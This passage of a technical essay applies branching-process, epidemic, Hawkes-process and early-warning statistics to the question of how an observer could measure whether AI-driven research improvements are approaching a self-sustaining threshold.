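
where w(a) is the distribution of generation times. If g is positive, e^(−ga) is below 1 at every delay, so the integral is below 1 and m is above 1. The sign of g therefore settles which side of the threshold the process is on, whatever the generation times are. But it does so only for a process without outside input, and laboratories keep adding staff and chips. Nor is g the growth rate of capability, which can grow exponentially while g is zero and m is 1.

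For a given growth rate g, the size of m depends on the generation times. If all offspring arrive after the same delay T, m = e^(gT), which is the highest value possible for that growth rate and mean delay. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean T, m = 1 + gT. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula for gamma-distributed delays, which covers the cases in between. For influenza in 1918, with cases growing at 0.20 a day and a mean delay of 2.85 days, the first formula gives 1.77 and the second gives 1.57. The delays observed in households give 1.73.

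For AI research, the mean delay probably affects m more than the shape of the delay distribution does. If the number of improvements per year doubles annually, m is about 1.35 to 1.41 for a mean delay of half a year and 2.4 to 4 for a mean delay of two years, depending on which of the two formulas applies.

### How many improvements it takes

An observer can tell a loop with a reproduction number of 0.95 from one at 1.05 by checking whether the estimate is below or above 1. If the standard error is 0.025, each true value is two standard errors from 1, and the observer is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The variance of the estimate is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance in offspring per parent and N is the number of parents, so the observer needs σ²/0.025² parents. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution with a mean near 1, σ² is also near 1, and N is about 1,600.

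Offspring numbers are usually more uneven than that. Epidemiologists describe the unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, in a distribution called the negative binomial, whose variance is

σ² = m + m²/k

A small k means a few parents have most of the offspring. In a 2005 paper on superspreading, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated k at 0.16 for SARS. With m at 1 and this value of k, the variance is 7.25, and 73 per cent of parents have no offspring, compared with 37 per cent under a Poisson distribution. The number of parents needed rises to about 11,600.

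| Offspring numbers | To tell 0.8 from 1.2 | To tell 0.9 from 1.1 | To tell 0.95 from 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| As uneven as monkeypox (k = 0.33) | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| As uneven as SARS (k = 0.16) | 725 | 2,900 | 11,600 |

A loop that adopts 100 improvements per half-year cycle would need eight years to supply 1,600 parents and 58 years to supply 11,600. A laboratory that logs 2,000 per cycle would have 1,600 within one cycle and 11,600 within three years, plus the wait for the last offspring. A large company might therefore have enough data, provided that its improvements are independent and m stays constant for three years. The second condition seems unlikely at the current pace of AI research.

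No one has established how much research improvements vary in the number of further improvements they lead to. I expect the distribution to be closer to that of SARS transmission than to a Poisson distribution, since most code changes lead to no further improvements and a few methods underlie almost all later ones.

For the ten chains above, if offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of 0.6 runs from 0.35 to 0.96, which excludes 1. If offspring numbers are as uneven as in SARS infections, the interval runs from 0.22 to 2.1, which includes 1.

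Assuming too little unevenness therefore produces false alarms. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated new sets of monkeypox chains without changing the reproduction number, then tested each set for a change. When they estimated the unevenness from the data, the test wrongly found a change in about 5 per cent of the larger sets, which is its intended error rate. When they assumed too little unevenness, the rate rose to between 11 and 16 per cent. Alarms triggered by a single large chain have the same weakness. Among 100 monkeypox chains, the largest has a 95 per cent chance of staying below 17 cases, but a Poisson model would put that limit at 10.

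### Dying out and surviving by luck

A supercritical chain can still end early, because its first few members may happen to have no offspring. The probability q that a chain with one founder dies out is the smallest solution of

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

where p_j is the probability of having j offspring. The equation holds because a chain dies out only if the chains started by all the founder's offspring die out too.

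| Reproduction number | Chance of dying out, Poisson | Chance of dying out, k = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% |

Suppose the reproduction number is 1.1 and the number of further improvements each improvement leads to varies as unevenly as SARS transmission did. Then the chains started by ten separate improvements will all die out 77 per cent of the time. So a few agent experiments that die out are weak evidence that the underlying process is subcritical.

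Studying only the early stages of chains that survive leads to the opposite error, making the reproduction number look much higher than it is. With Poisson offspring and a reproduction number of 1.1, for example, the founders of chains that never die out have 2.0 offspring on average.

Survival also biases estimates from long records of subcritical processes. Braunsteins, Hautphenne and Minuesa (2020), in *Parameter estimation in branching processes with almost sure extinction*, prove that among subcritical lineages that are still alive, the Harris estimate converges to 1, whatever the true value. The formula for m̂ − 1 shows why. A subcritical lineage that survives by luck stays small, so the difference in size between its first and last generations stays small too, while the total number of parents keeps growing. Braunsteins and colleagues constructed two estimators that converge to the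 true value even among survivors, and that also work at or above the threshold. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) develops such estimators for processes in which births and deaths can happen at any moment. Without such a correction, an estimate near 1 from a small, long-lived lineage is weak evidence of the true value.

Estimates are least reliable near the threshold for other reasons as well. The mean size of a finished chain is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99, and with Poisson offspring the standard deviations are about 30 and 1,000. The chain method then depends on a few very large chains that a short record probably doesn't contain. The usual confidence intervals can also fail, because they assume that errors follow a bell curve. *A Fluctuation Limit Theorem of Branching Processes with Immigration and Statistical Applications* (2009) notes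 that, for processes with outside input, the errors of the standard least-squares estimate don't follow a bell curve at or near the threshold, even in long records. This is partly because a run of large generations raises the estimate and also supplies more parents, so an estimate that is too high looks more precise than one that is too low.

### Why a rise is harder to detect than a fall

Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, asked how quickly even an ideal observer could detect the reproduction number crossing 1. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with every case reported and the distribution of generation times known. They then compared the estimate available on a given day with the best estimate from the whole epidemic. The real-time estimate lagged at least 5 to 10 times longer when the reproduction number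 rose above 1 than when it fell below 1. The lag for a rise was on the order of one generation time.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of past cases. In the epidemic model, the standard error is at best √(R/Λ), where R is the reproduction number and Λ is the number of past cases, weighted by how infectious they still are. Data are usually plentiful when R falls below 1, because a large outbreak has just occurred, and scarce when R rises above 1 after a quiet period.

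Staff at a leading AI company keep the number of improvements high, so the company is not in a quiet period. Parag and Donnelly find that when case numbers are high, a rise shows up without much delay if it affects most of the cases. If it affects only one group, the other groups hide it, because the overall reproduction number is an average weighted by group size. Suppose 900 improvements belong to areas of research with a reproduction number of 0.9, and 100 belong to one area, such as making models run faster, where it is 1.5. The overall reproduction number starts at 0.96. The total number of improvements falls for two cycles, from 1,000 to 960 and then 954, even though one area is supercritical from the start. It then rises to 994 and 1,097.

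Counting each area separately would reveal the rise sooner, but the samples would be smaller and noisier. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* proposes a compromise, an overall number that gives more weight to groups where spread is fastest, and tests it on six COVID-19 datasets. Parag and Donnelly expect new kinds of data, such as wastewater tests, to help more than better statistics on case counts. They also argue that acting early may be worth some false alarms. Their delays are a lower limit for AI research, because no one knows the distribution of generation times there and the half-year in Burtsev's scenarios is only an assumption.

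### Deciding what to count

Improvements are harder to count than infected people because the unit is less obvious. An improvement could be a merged code change, a successful experiment or a new training method, and each choice gives a different family tree. The choice matters little if the unit stays the same over time. If every improvement consisted of ten code changes, counting code changes would make every generation ten times as large, and the ratio between generations would not change. But if AI systems split the same work into 10 per cent more pieces each cycle, a loop with a true reproduction number of 1 will appear to be at 1.1. Such drift is plausible, given that Anthropic already thinks the amount of merged code overstates its real gains.

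The size of improvements matters because they can become less valuable as they become more numerous. If each one leads to 1.2 others that are 20 per cent smaller, the count is supercritical, growing by 20 per cent per cycle. But the loop is running down, because the total gain shrinks by 4 per cent per cycle (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). An observer can weight each improvement by its measured effect, such as the percentage of computing power it saves, but small effects are hard to separate from noise. Counting only improvements above a fixed size avoids some of that noise, but omits small improvements that may have led to large ones.

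The hardest decision is how to divide credit when an improvement has several parents. Suppose each of 100 improvements builds on two from the previous generation, which also had 100. If both parents get full credit, every improvement counts twice and the estimated reproduction number is 2, even though the generations are not growing. To avoid this double counting, the shares of credit for each improvement have to add up to 1.

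Asking whether the improvement would have happened without a given parent doesn't produce such shares. If both parents were indispensable, each gets full credit and the shares add up to 2, while neither gets any credit if either would have been enough. Epidemiologists have an easier rule, which is to credit whichever infectious person transmits the disease first. But *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (Kenah, Lipsitch and Robins, 2007) shows that observed generation times become shorter when several sources compete to infect the same person. A rule that credits only the first sufficient parent could shorten measured generation times in research in the same way.

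Some improvements credited to the loop may have come partly from people outside it. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith report that investigators could not always tell whether a mother had caught monkeypox from her sick child or from infected meat. When they treated every cluster of cases as a single chain, ignoring 22 extra infections from animals, their estimate of the reproduction number rose from 0.30 to 0.40. It is similarly hard to assign credit when an AI system turns a researcher's idea into working code, and the usual log of code changes would record only who submitted the code.

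## How outside inputs and missing records distort the count

The estimators described so far treat every improvement after the first generation as the offspring of an earlier one in the record. In a laboratory, some improvements come from outside input, others are never recorded, and the offspring of recent ones have yet to appear. Some of these problems make the reproduction number look too high and others too low, so an observer can't correct for them with a single safety margin.

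### Growth that comes from the inputs

Branching-process theory calls individuals who arrive from outside immigrants. If h of them arrive in each cycle, the expected size of the next generation is

next generation = m × current generation + h

When h is constant and m is below 1, the total settles at h/(1 − m), which was 500 for the earlier subcritical loop with outside help. When h grows, the total keeps growing too, as it would if m were 0.5 and outside input grew by 20 per cent a cycle.

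| Cycle | All improvements | Offspring of the previous cycle | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 144 | 60 | 84 |
| 3 | 173 | 72 | 101 |
| 4 | 207 | 86 | 121 |

If outside input grows by 20 per cent a cycle, the Harris estimator will in the long run give 1.2 for any loop whose true reproduction number is below 1.2. A loop with a reproduction number of 1.2 and no outside input would produce totals that grow at the same rate, and would get the same estimate.

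The usual way to allow for outside input is to plot each generation's size against the previous one's and fit a straight line. If the input is constant, the slope is m and the intercept is h. The method fails here because every point lies on a line through zero with a slope of 1.2.

Figures for staff and chips can't distinguish the two explanations either if they grow in step with the improvements. The explanations predict different counts only when outside input starts growing at a different rate. If hiring stopped after cycle 4 and outside contributions stayed at 121, the loop with a reproduction number of 0.5 would produce 225 improvements in cycle 5, while the loop at 1.2, which never depended on the new staff, would produce 249. An observer would therefore learn more from a hiring freeze than from several years of steady expansion.

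Epidemiologists have the same problem with imported cases, meaning people who were infected abroad. Roberts and Nishiura (2011), in *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases*, reanalysed the first weeks of the 2009 influenza pandemic in New Zealand and found that an earlier study had overestimated the reproduction number because it did not account for how long imported cases had already been infected or for the delays introduced by international travel.

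### The dispute over financial markets

An instructive dispute about outside input concerns share prices. Traders react to news but also to price changes, so one change can set off others. Since 2012, two groups of researchers have disagreed about whether the reproduction number of price changes is below 1 or almost exactly 1.

Both groups use a model called a Hawkes process, in which the expected rate of events at time t is

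λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The background rate, μ, covers events that come from outside, such as reactions to news. The sum runs over all earlier events, and φ is how much an event at time tᵢ still raises the rate at time t. The area under φ is the reproduction number, m. If μ is constant and m is below 1, m is also the share of events triggered by earlier ones.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to 24 million price changes in a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed a constant background within each. The estimated reproduction number was about 0.3 between 1998 and 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onwards, and they linked the rise to the spread of automated trading. It reached 0.95 during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading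 drove prices down within minutes. An observer of AI research would look for a similar pattern, in which the reproduction number climbs towards 1 as machines take over the work.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found no such climb. They fitted two months of trading at a time and let an event's influence fade over days or weeks. The reproduction number stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the earlier result, they simulated a market with a reproduction number of exactly 1 in which reactions became faster over the years. When they analysed the simulation in 30-minute windows, their estimate was below 1 and rose steadily, because a growing share of reactions fell inside the window.

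AI research could produce the same illusion. Suppose the reproduction number stays at 0.9 and an observer counts only the offspring that appear within a year of each improvement. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, the observer finds 0.35 offspring per improvement. If AI then cuts the mean delay to half a year, the observer finds 0.78, although each improvement still eventually leads to 0.9 others.

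Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that the two-month windows were at fault. They simulated records with known reproduction numbers and fitted the same kind of model to them.

| Simulated record | True m | Estimated m |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events, at each day's actual rate of price changes | 0 | about 1 |
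| The same, without unusually short trading days | 0 | above 0.8 |
| Two halves whose background rates differ by 40 per cent | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two halves whose background rates differ by 60 per cent | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two halves with different reproduction numbers | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Independent events with falsely precise timestamps | 0 | 0.86 |

The number of price changes per day varied by a factor of two to five within two months. Hardiman and colleagues had allowed for the usual pattern of activity within a day but not for differences between days, so in their model the extra events on a busy day could only count as triggered by other events. The standard check of the model's fit didn't reveal the problem. The last row of the table has another cause. If an exchange releases events in one-second bundles and an analyst spreads each bundle over a millisecond, unrelated events look like rapid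 reactions to one another. A company that announces a quarter's worth of improvements on one release date would create similar bunching.

Hardiman and Bouchaud next tried a method that needs no assumption about how reactions fade. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) compares the mean and variance of the number of events in long windows:

m̂ = 1 − √(mean / variance)

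For independent events at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and the estimate is 0. Triggering makes the counts more uneven and raises the estimate. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, reports that this method again put the market close to 1. But a changing background rate also makes counts uneven. Suppose events are independent, with an average of 80 in half the windows and 120 in the other half. The mean is 100 and the variance is 500, so the estimate is 0.55 although the true value is 0. With ten times as many events in every window, the estimate rises to 0.84, so collecting more data increases the error.

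The obvious remedy is to let the background vary. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) did this in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, using a statistical criterion that penalises needless flexibility, and strongly rejected a value of 1. A follow-up by Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, found that assuming a constant background makes little difference in windows of up to two hours but raises the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows that span days. With a flexible background, Wehrli and Sornette (2022), in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, estimated about 0.8 for the S&P 500 contract and about 0.6 for the euro–dollar exchange rate. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted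 to financial data* (2014) had also arrived at about 0.8, and found that no version of the model fitted periods longer than a day.

A flexible background can err in the other direction, though. Filimonov and Sornette warn that if it follows total activity too closely, it counts triggered events as background and pushes the estimate towards 0. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proves that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. A reaction that comes after a long delay looks almost the same as an event from outside, and no estimator can reliably separate the two in a limited record. In the worst case, the error shrinks only as T^(−γ/(2γ+1)), where T is the length of the record and γ, between 0 and 1, is smaller the more slowly reactions fade. Halving the error requires a record 16 times as long when γ is 0.5, and four times as long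 when reactions fade quickly.

*A sparsity test for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2024) notes that values near 1 recur in most conventional markets and cites a theoretical argument that they reflect the absence of risk-free profits. However, it finds only about 0.45 for price changes in German electricity futures. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026), which counts orders rather than price changes, finds about 0.95.

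On balance, the evidence favours a value below 1 for the S&P 500 contract. The replies show that Hardiman and colleagues' method can report 1 for a market with no feedback at all, so their estimates are weak evidence that markets are critical. The replies are less convincing about 0.8, because that figure depends on how much of the slow variation in trading is attributed to outside causes. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which reviews these disputes, reports that seismologists who assumed a constant background also wrongly concluded that the reproduction number of earthquakes was close to 1.

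The warning is stronger for AI research, because a 40 per cent difference in background rates was enough to make a reproduction number of 0.5 look like 0.9, and staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew by far more than that each year. An analyst can include a measured driver, such as headcount, in the background rate and test whether it matters, as *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) does. *A non-local estimator for locally stationary Hawkes processes* (2025) offers a test of whether the reproduction number has changed while the background rate was also changing, which is close to what an observer waiting for a crossing needs to know. Herrera-Marín's limit still applies to both methods. If someone takes up an idea that has lain unused for five years, a short record will probably make the resulting work look like outside input.

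### Improvements that never enter the record

Missing records affect each method differently. If a laboratory logs a random half of its improvements, every generation looks half its true size, so the ratio between generations stays the same on average. But an observer who traces descent will find only half of each logged parent's offspring, and a reproduction number of 1.2 will look like 0.6. The chain method also underestimates the number, because a missing link splits one chain into two and the second appears to have started from outside.

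The ratio of improvements between generations is reliable only if the share of improvements that gets logged stays constant. If that share rises from 50 to 55 per cent from one generation to the next, the measured ratio will be 10 per cent too high. If AI companies publish a shrinking share of their work, outsiders who count published improvements will underestimate the ratio.

With constant outside input, an observer would use the slope of the line between successive generations, and missing records flatten that slope. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, worked out by how much. Let A be the true level of activity, a the observed level and α the share observed. The slope of the line between observations k steps apart is

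r_k = b · m^k, where b = α² · Var(A) / Var(a)

The usual estimate of the reproduction number, m, is r₁, which equals m only if b is 1. When records are missing at random, the observed counts are noisier, which lowers b below 1 and makes the estimate too low. In a simulated network of nerve cells with a reproduction number of 0.9, observing 10 per cent of the cells gave an estimate of 0.31, and observing 1 per cent gave 0.05. Longer recordings don't remove this error.

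The remedy relies on b being the same at every lag. If b is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the slopes at lags of one, two and three steps are 0.27, 0.243 and 0.219. All are far below 0.9, but each is 0.9 times the one before. Wilting and Priesemann therefore fit the curve b · m^k to the slopes at many lags, which lets them estimate m without knowing what share of the activity they observed. For 50 cells in a cat's visual cortex, the usual method estimated m at 0.27 and theirs estimated it at 0.98. They also deleted cases at random from Germany's measles reports, which were nearly complete. The usual estimate fell as they deleted more cases, while theirs did not change.

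This method would suit a laboratory that logs only some of its improvements, provided that the logged share and the outside input stay roughly constant. It also needs a long series. Five years of quarterly counts would give only 20 points, too few to measure how the slopes decline. Steady growth in staff would make all the counts rise together, so the slopes would hardly decline from one lag to the next, and the estimate would be near 1 or above it. Wilting and Priesemann test for such drift before they trust a result.

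### Successes that crowd out failures

The estimate is too high when records of failed projects are missing. Suppose many teams each start an agent run from one improvement, the true reproduction number is 0.8, and the number of offspring per improvement follows a Poisson distribution. After three cycles, about a quarter of the runs are still going. These survivors have an average of about two improvements in their latest generation, so they seem to have grown by about 27 per cent a cycle. If the teams publish only these runs, the loops will look supercritical to readers even though all of them are subcritical.

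Filimonov and Sornette (2012) point out a selection bias in earlier studies of book sales and YouTube views. The researchers had chosen blockbusters, and a process that produces a blockbuster is likely to be near the threshold. A history of AI research that starts from famous papers would have the same flaw. Disease outbreaks can also attract attention because they are unusually intense. In May 2009, the early growth of pandemic influenza in Japan led to reproduction number estimates between 2.0 and 2.6. According to Nishiura, Chowell and colleagues (2010), in *Pros and cons of estimating the reproduction number from early epidemic growth*, these estimates captured the intensity of an initial outbreak among schoolchildren.

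The best protection is to list the runs before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then count all of them. If records of the failures are already lost, an analyst can use estimators that account for survival, such as those of Braunsteins and colleagues, but must know the rule used to select which runs stayed in the record.

Early estimates can be too high even when nobody has selected only the successes. *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number* tested several methods on simulated epidemics in which a constant share of cases was detected. The methods frequently overestimated the reproduction number. One reason is that surveillance usually begins after the first few generations of infection. Brizzi, O’Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022), in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*, correct for this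 by assuming exponential growth and extrapolating backwards to fill in the missing generations.

Missing early records can raise or lower the estimate, depending on the model. The method of Cori and colleagues attributes the offspring of missing cases to known past cases, so the estimate is too high. A Hawkes model with a background term can treat the same offspring as arrivals from outside, which makes the estimate too low. Two analysts using these different models on the same log of AI improvements, with the same early records missing, could therefore make opposite errors.

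### Offspring still to come

The newest improvements have had little time to produce offspring. Suppose the true reproduction number is 1.2, delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of half a year, and an observer counts the offspring produced so far by all improvements from the past year. Only 57 per cent of the eventual offspring will have appeared, so the estimate will be 0.68 and a supercritical loop will look subcritical. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* finds the same downward bias in simulated epidemics when the data stop before all infected people have developed symptoms.

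The observer can divide the estimate by the share of offspring that should have appeared by now, which restores it to 1.2 if the assumed delays are right. If the mean delay is really a year, only 37 per cent will have appeared, and the corrected estimate will be 0.78. The observer can also count only improvements that are at least two years old. With a mean delay of half a year, these have had 98 per cent or more of their offspring, but the result describes the loop as it was two years ago.

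Delay also distorts the generation times. In a growing process most parents are recent, so tracing each improvement back to its parent will turn up mostly short delays. If the number of improvements doubles every year and delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, the traced delays will average only ten months. Using ten months in the formula that links growth to the reproduction number gives about 1.6 instead of the true 2.4. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* examines this error and two others in the timing and tracing of infections. All three lower the estimate, and together they could lower it by 23 per cent in a setting like the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

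### Using a known source, as reactor operators do

Nuclear reactor operators use outside input as a measuring tool. Before a reactor can sustain its own reaction, they place a steady source of neutrons inside it. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, the neutron level settles at the source's strength multiplied by 1/(1 − k), a factor known as source multiplication. This is the formula h/(1 − m) again, and the factor grows without limit as k approaches 1.

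The count grows without limit near the threshold, which makes it hard to extrapolate, so operators plot its inverse, which is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at the threshold. They add fuel in steps, wait for the count to settle each time and extend a line through the latest points. Suppose the inverse count has fallen to 0.5 of its starting value after 20 units of fuel and to 0.3 after 28. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 40 units, which gives the operators an estimate of the threshold before they reach it. The detector may catch only one neutron in a thousand, but as long as that share stays constant, it changes the height of the curve and not where it reaches zero.

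Wehrli and Sornette make a related comparison for markets. Their reproduction numbers of 0.8 for the S&P 500 and 0.6 for the euro–dollar rate imply that feedback multiplies the effect of outside news on price volatility by about 5 and 2.5. Other economists had estimated how much prices should move if they reflected only economic fundamentals. Actual movements were 5 to 13 times as large for the S&P 500 and 2.3 times as large for the euro–dollar rate. The two sets of figures match only roughly, but the match is evidence against a reproduction number of exactly 1, which would imply unlimited multiplication.

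For AI research, the equivalent plot would show the share of improvements that come from outside against capability. If that share fell from 50 to 20 per cent as capability rose, the reproduction number, calculated as one minus the share, would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8. This calculation assumes that outside input is steady. In the example with 20 per cent growth, 70 of the 120 improvements in cycle 1 come from outside, or 58 per cent, so the formula gives 0.42 instead of 0.5. Growing input lowers this estimate but raises the ratio between generations. An observer who knows the outside contribution in each cycle can avoid both errors by subtracting it first, which gives (120 − 70)/100 = 0.5.

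Without that knowledge, the observer has to wait for the total to settle, which takes a long time near the threshold. After a change, the remaining gap to the new level is multiplied by the reproduction number, m, each cycle. Closing at least 90 per cent of the gap takes four cycles if m is 0.5, but 22 cycles if m is 0.9, which is eleven years if a cycle lasts half a year.

A company could come closer to a reactor's conditions by keeping one team's staff and computing power constant while giving it successive models. The source would still vary, because a better model also helps the team's researchers carry out their own ideas, and the rest of the company would keep giving the team new tools.

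## Slow recovery from disturbances as a warning sign

A subcritical loop takes longer to settle after a disturbance as it nears the threshold of 1. This makes reactor-style measurements tedious near the threshold, but it also means that a loop that settles more slowly than it used to has probably moved closer to 1. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and ecologists and climate scientists look for it in the ordinary fluctuations of lakes, populations and temperature records. *Anticipating Critical Transitions*, by Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, describes such indicators as generic because they can be used without detailed knowledge of the system. They would therefore suit outsiders who can see an AI company's capability scores but not its logs.

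### How slower recovery shows up in a record

Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a steady level because small shocks keep pushing it away and it keeps drifting back. Let y be its distance from that level and κ the recovery rate, so that without new shocks y would shrink in proportion to e^(−κt). The recovery time, 1/κ, is how long y takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. If someone measures y at regular intervals of length Δt, each measurement is what remains of the previous one plus the new shocks, ε:

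y_{t+1} = α · y_t + ε_t, where α = e^(−κΔt)

The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next. The derivation in *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) multiplies both sides by y_t and takes averages. The new shocks are unrelated to the current value, so their term averages to zero, and the autocorrelation comes out as α. The variance V has to satisfy V = α²V + s², where s² is the variance of the shocks, so

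V = s² / (1 − α²)

As the recovery rate falls to zero, the autocorrelation rises to 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Recovery time, in measurement intervals | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 26 |

A branching process with constant outside input follows the same equation. If an observer counts improvements once per generation, α equals m, so the slope of the line relating each generation's count to the previous one's is the lag-one autocorrelation. People who look for warning signs usually care more about whether this autocorrelation is rising than about its value. Measurement errors make the value too low, but if the errors stay about the same size, a real rise should still be visible.

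*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) ties slowing down to bifurcations, points at which a gradual change in conditions makes a steady state lose its stability. A single large shock can also push a system out of a stable state, with no slowing beforehand. A reproduction number that drifts up through 1 is a bifurcation, though a gentle one, because nothing jumps at the moment of crossing. The warning signals can still appear before a gentle crossing, but an observer can't use them to tell how dramatic the crossing will be, since Kefi (2013) found rising variance and autocorrelation in ecosystem models before both catastrophic and non-catastrophic shifts.

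### The usual procedure

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. Its main example is a simulated pasture where grazing slowly increases over 1,000 time steps and the vegetation collapses at about step 970.

1. They kept only the data from before the collapse and made sure that the points were evenly spaced, with no gaps.
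2. They subtracted a smoothed version of the curve from the data. A rising or falling average makes neighbouring values alike even when recovery is fast, so a trend left in the data can produce a false signal.
3. They calculated the autocorrelation in a window half as long as the record, slid the window forward one step at a time, and measured the trend in the results with Kendall's tau. This statistic compares every pair of values and subtracts the share in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. A steady rise gives 1, and the autocorrelation scored 0.94.
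4. They repeated the analysis with windows from 25 to 75 per cent of the record and with different amounts of smoothing. Autocorrelation rose whatever they chose. The standard deviation sometimes fell under light smoothing, probably because the smoothed curve followed the data so closely that subtracting it removed most of the fluctuations.
5. They fitted a model with no approaching collapse to the detrended data, used it to generate 1,000 surrogate records of the same length, and checked how often chance alone produced an equally strong trend.

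The last step matters because neighbouring windows of 485 points share 484 of them, so the indicator drifts smoothly and a high tau can easily arise by chance. In this example, at most one surrogate in a thousand had a trend as strong as the one in autocorrelation. For the standard deviation, 7 per cent of surrogates had a trend as strong, which misses the usual 5 per cent standard. This was a favourable case, with nearly a thousand evenly spaced points, a slow approach, and analysts who knew where to cut the record, which someone watching for a crossing in real time doesn't know.

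### Water fleas, yeast and cyanobacteria

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, reduced the food supply of laboratory populations of water fleas until they died out, and kept other populations in constant conditions as a reference group. Four indicators showed signs of the coming transition as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before it happened. The reference group was essential because the fleas' numbers were still settling when the food began to run short, and without it, it was hard to separate that settling from the effect of the shortage. An AI company has no second company with unchanging models to serve as a reference group.

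The yeast experiments in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) had a known threshold for collapse. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their own walls, so each cell feeds its neighbours, and a population that becomes too sparse can't recover. Every day, Dai and colleagues moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they transferred one cell in 750. They tested eight dilution factors, with many starting densities, to find which populations survived. A dense population could sustain itself up to a factor of about 1,600, but above that every population died out.

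They then let at least 46 populations settle at each dilution factor and followed their fluctuations for five days. The fluctuations stayed correlated for less than two days far from the threshold and more than a week close to it, equivalent to a rise in day-to-day autocorrelation from below 0.61 to above 0.87. They also became more than four times as large relative to the average density. This increase became substantial at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the threshold. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, did not change systematically, although other researchers had proposed it as a warning sign. In a separate test, the team added salt for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones died out, so the changes in the fluctuations had reflected a real loss of resilience.

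Dai and colleagues criticised the water flea experiment because nobody had located its threshold directly and because the transition was probably gradual. The second point makes the experiment more relevant to AI research, because a research loop is more like a population whose growth factor passes through 1 than a yeast culture that collapses suddenly. However, the fleas' growth factor fell below 1, whereas that of a research loop becoming self-sustaining would rise above it.

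Disturbing a system on purpose and timing its return measures recovery more directly than observing its natural fluctuations. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) did this in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, using cyanobacteria that collapse when the light becomes too strong. Recovery slowed as the light approached that level. A disturbance of known size is easier to distinguish from background noise than natural fluctuations are, but each measurement takes longer near the threshold. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* also reports difficulty measuring near the threshold, in yeast. The populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, but noise made measurements in between so difficult that the researchers used a fitted model to estimate the threshold at about 1,505.

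### A disease that approaches the threshold from below

An infectious disease with a reproduction number R below 1 persists only because infected people keep arriving from elsewhere. If the average person stays infectious for a time D, an unusual cluster of cases fades with a recovery time of D/(1 − R). With an infectious period of one week, the recovery time is two weeks when R is 0.5 and ten weeks when R is 0.9.

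O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, worked out how this affects autocorrelation and variance, then tested whether the changes were detectable. In one set of simulations, vaccinating 96 per cent of newborns held a measles-like disease in check in a population of 100,000, with 14 infections a year coming from outside. Vaccination then fell by 0.2 percentage points a year, which raised the reproduction number from 0.68 to 1 in about ten years. They ran 500 of these simulations and 500 with constant vaccination, then compared the trends in the indicators between the two sets.

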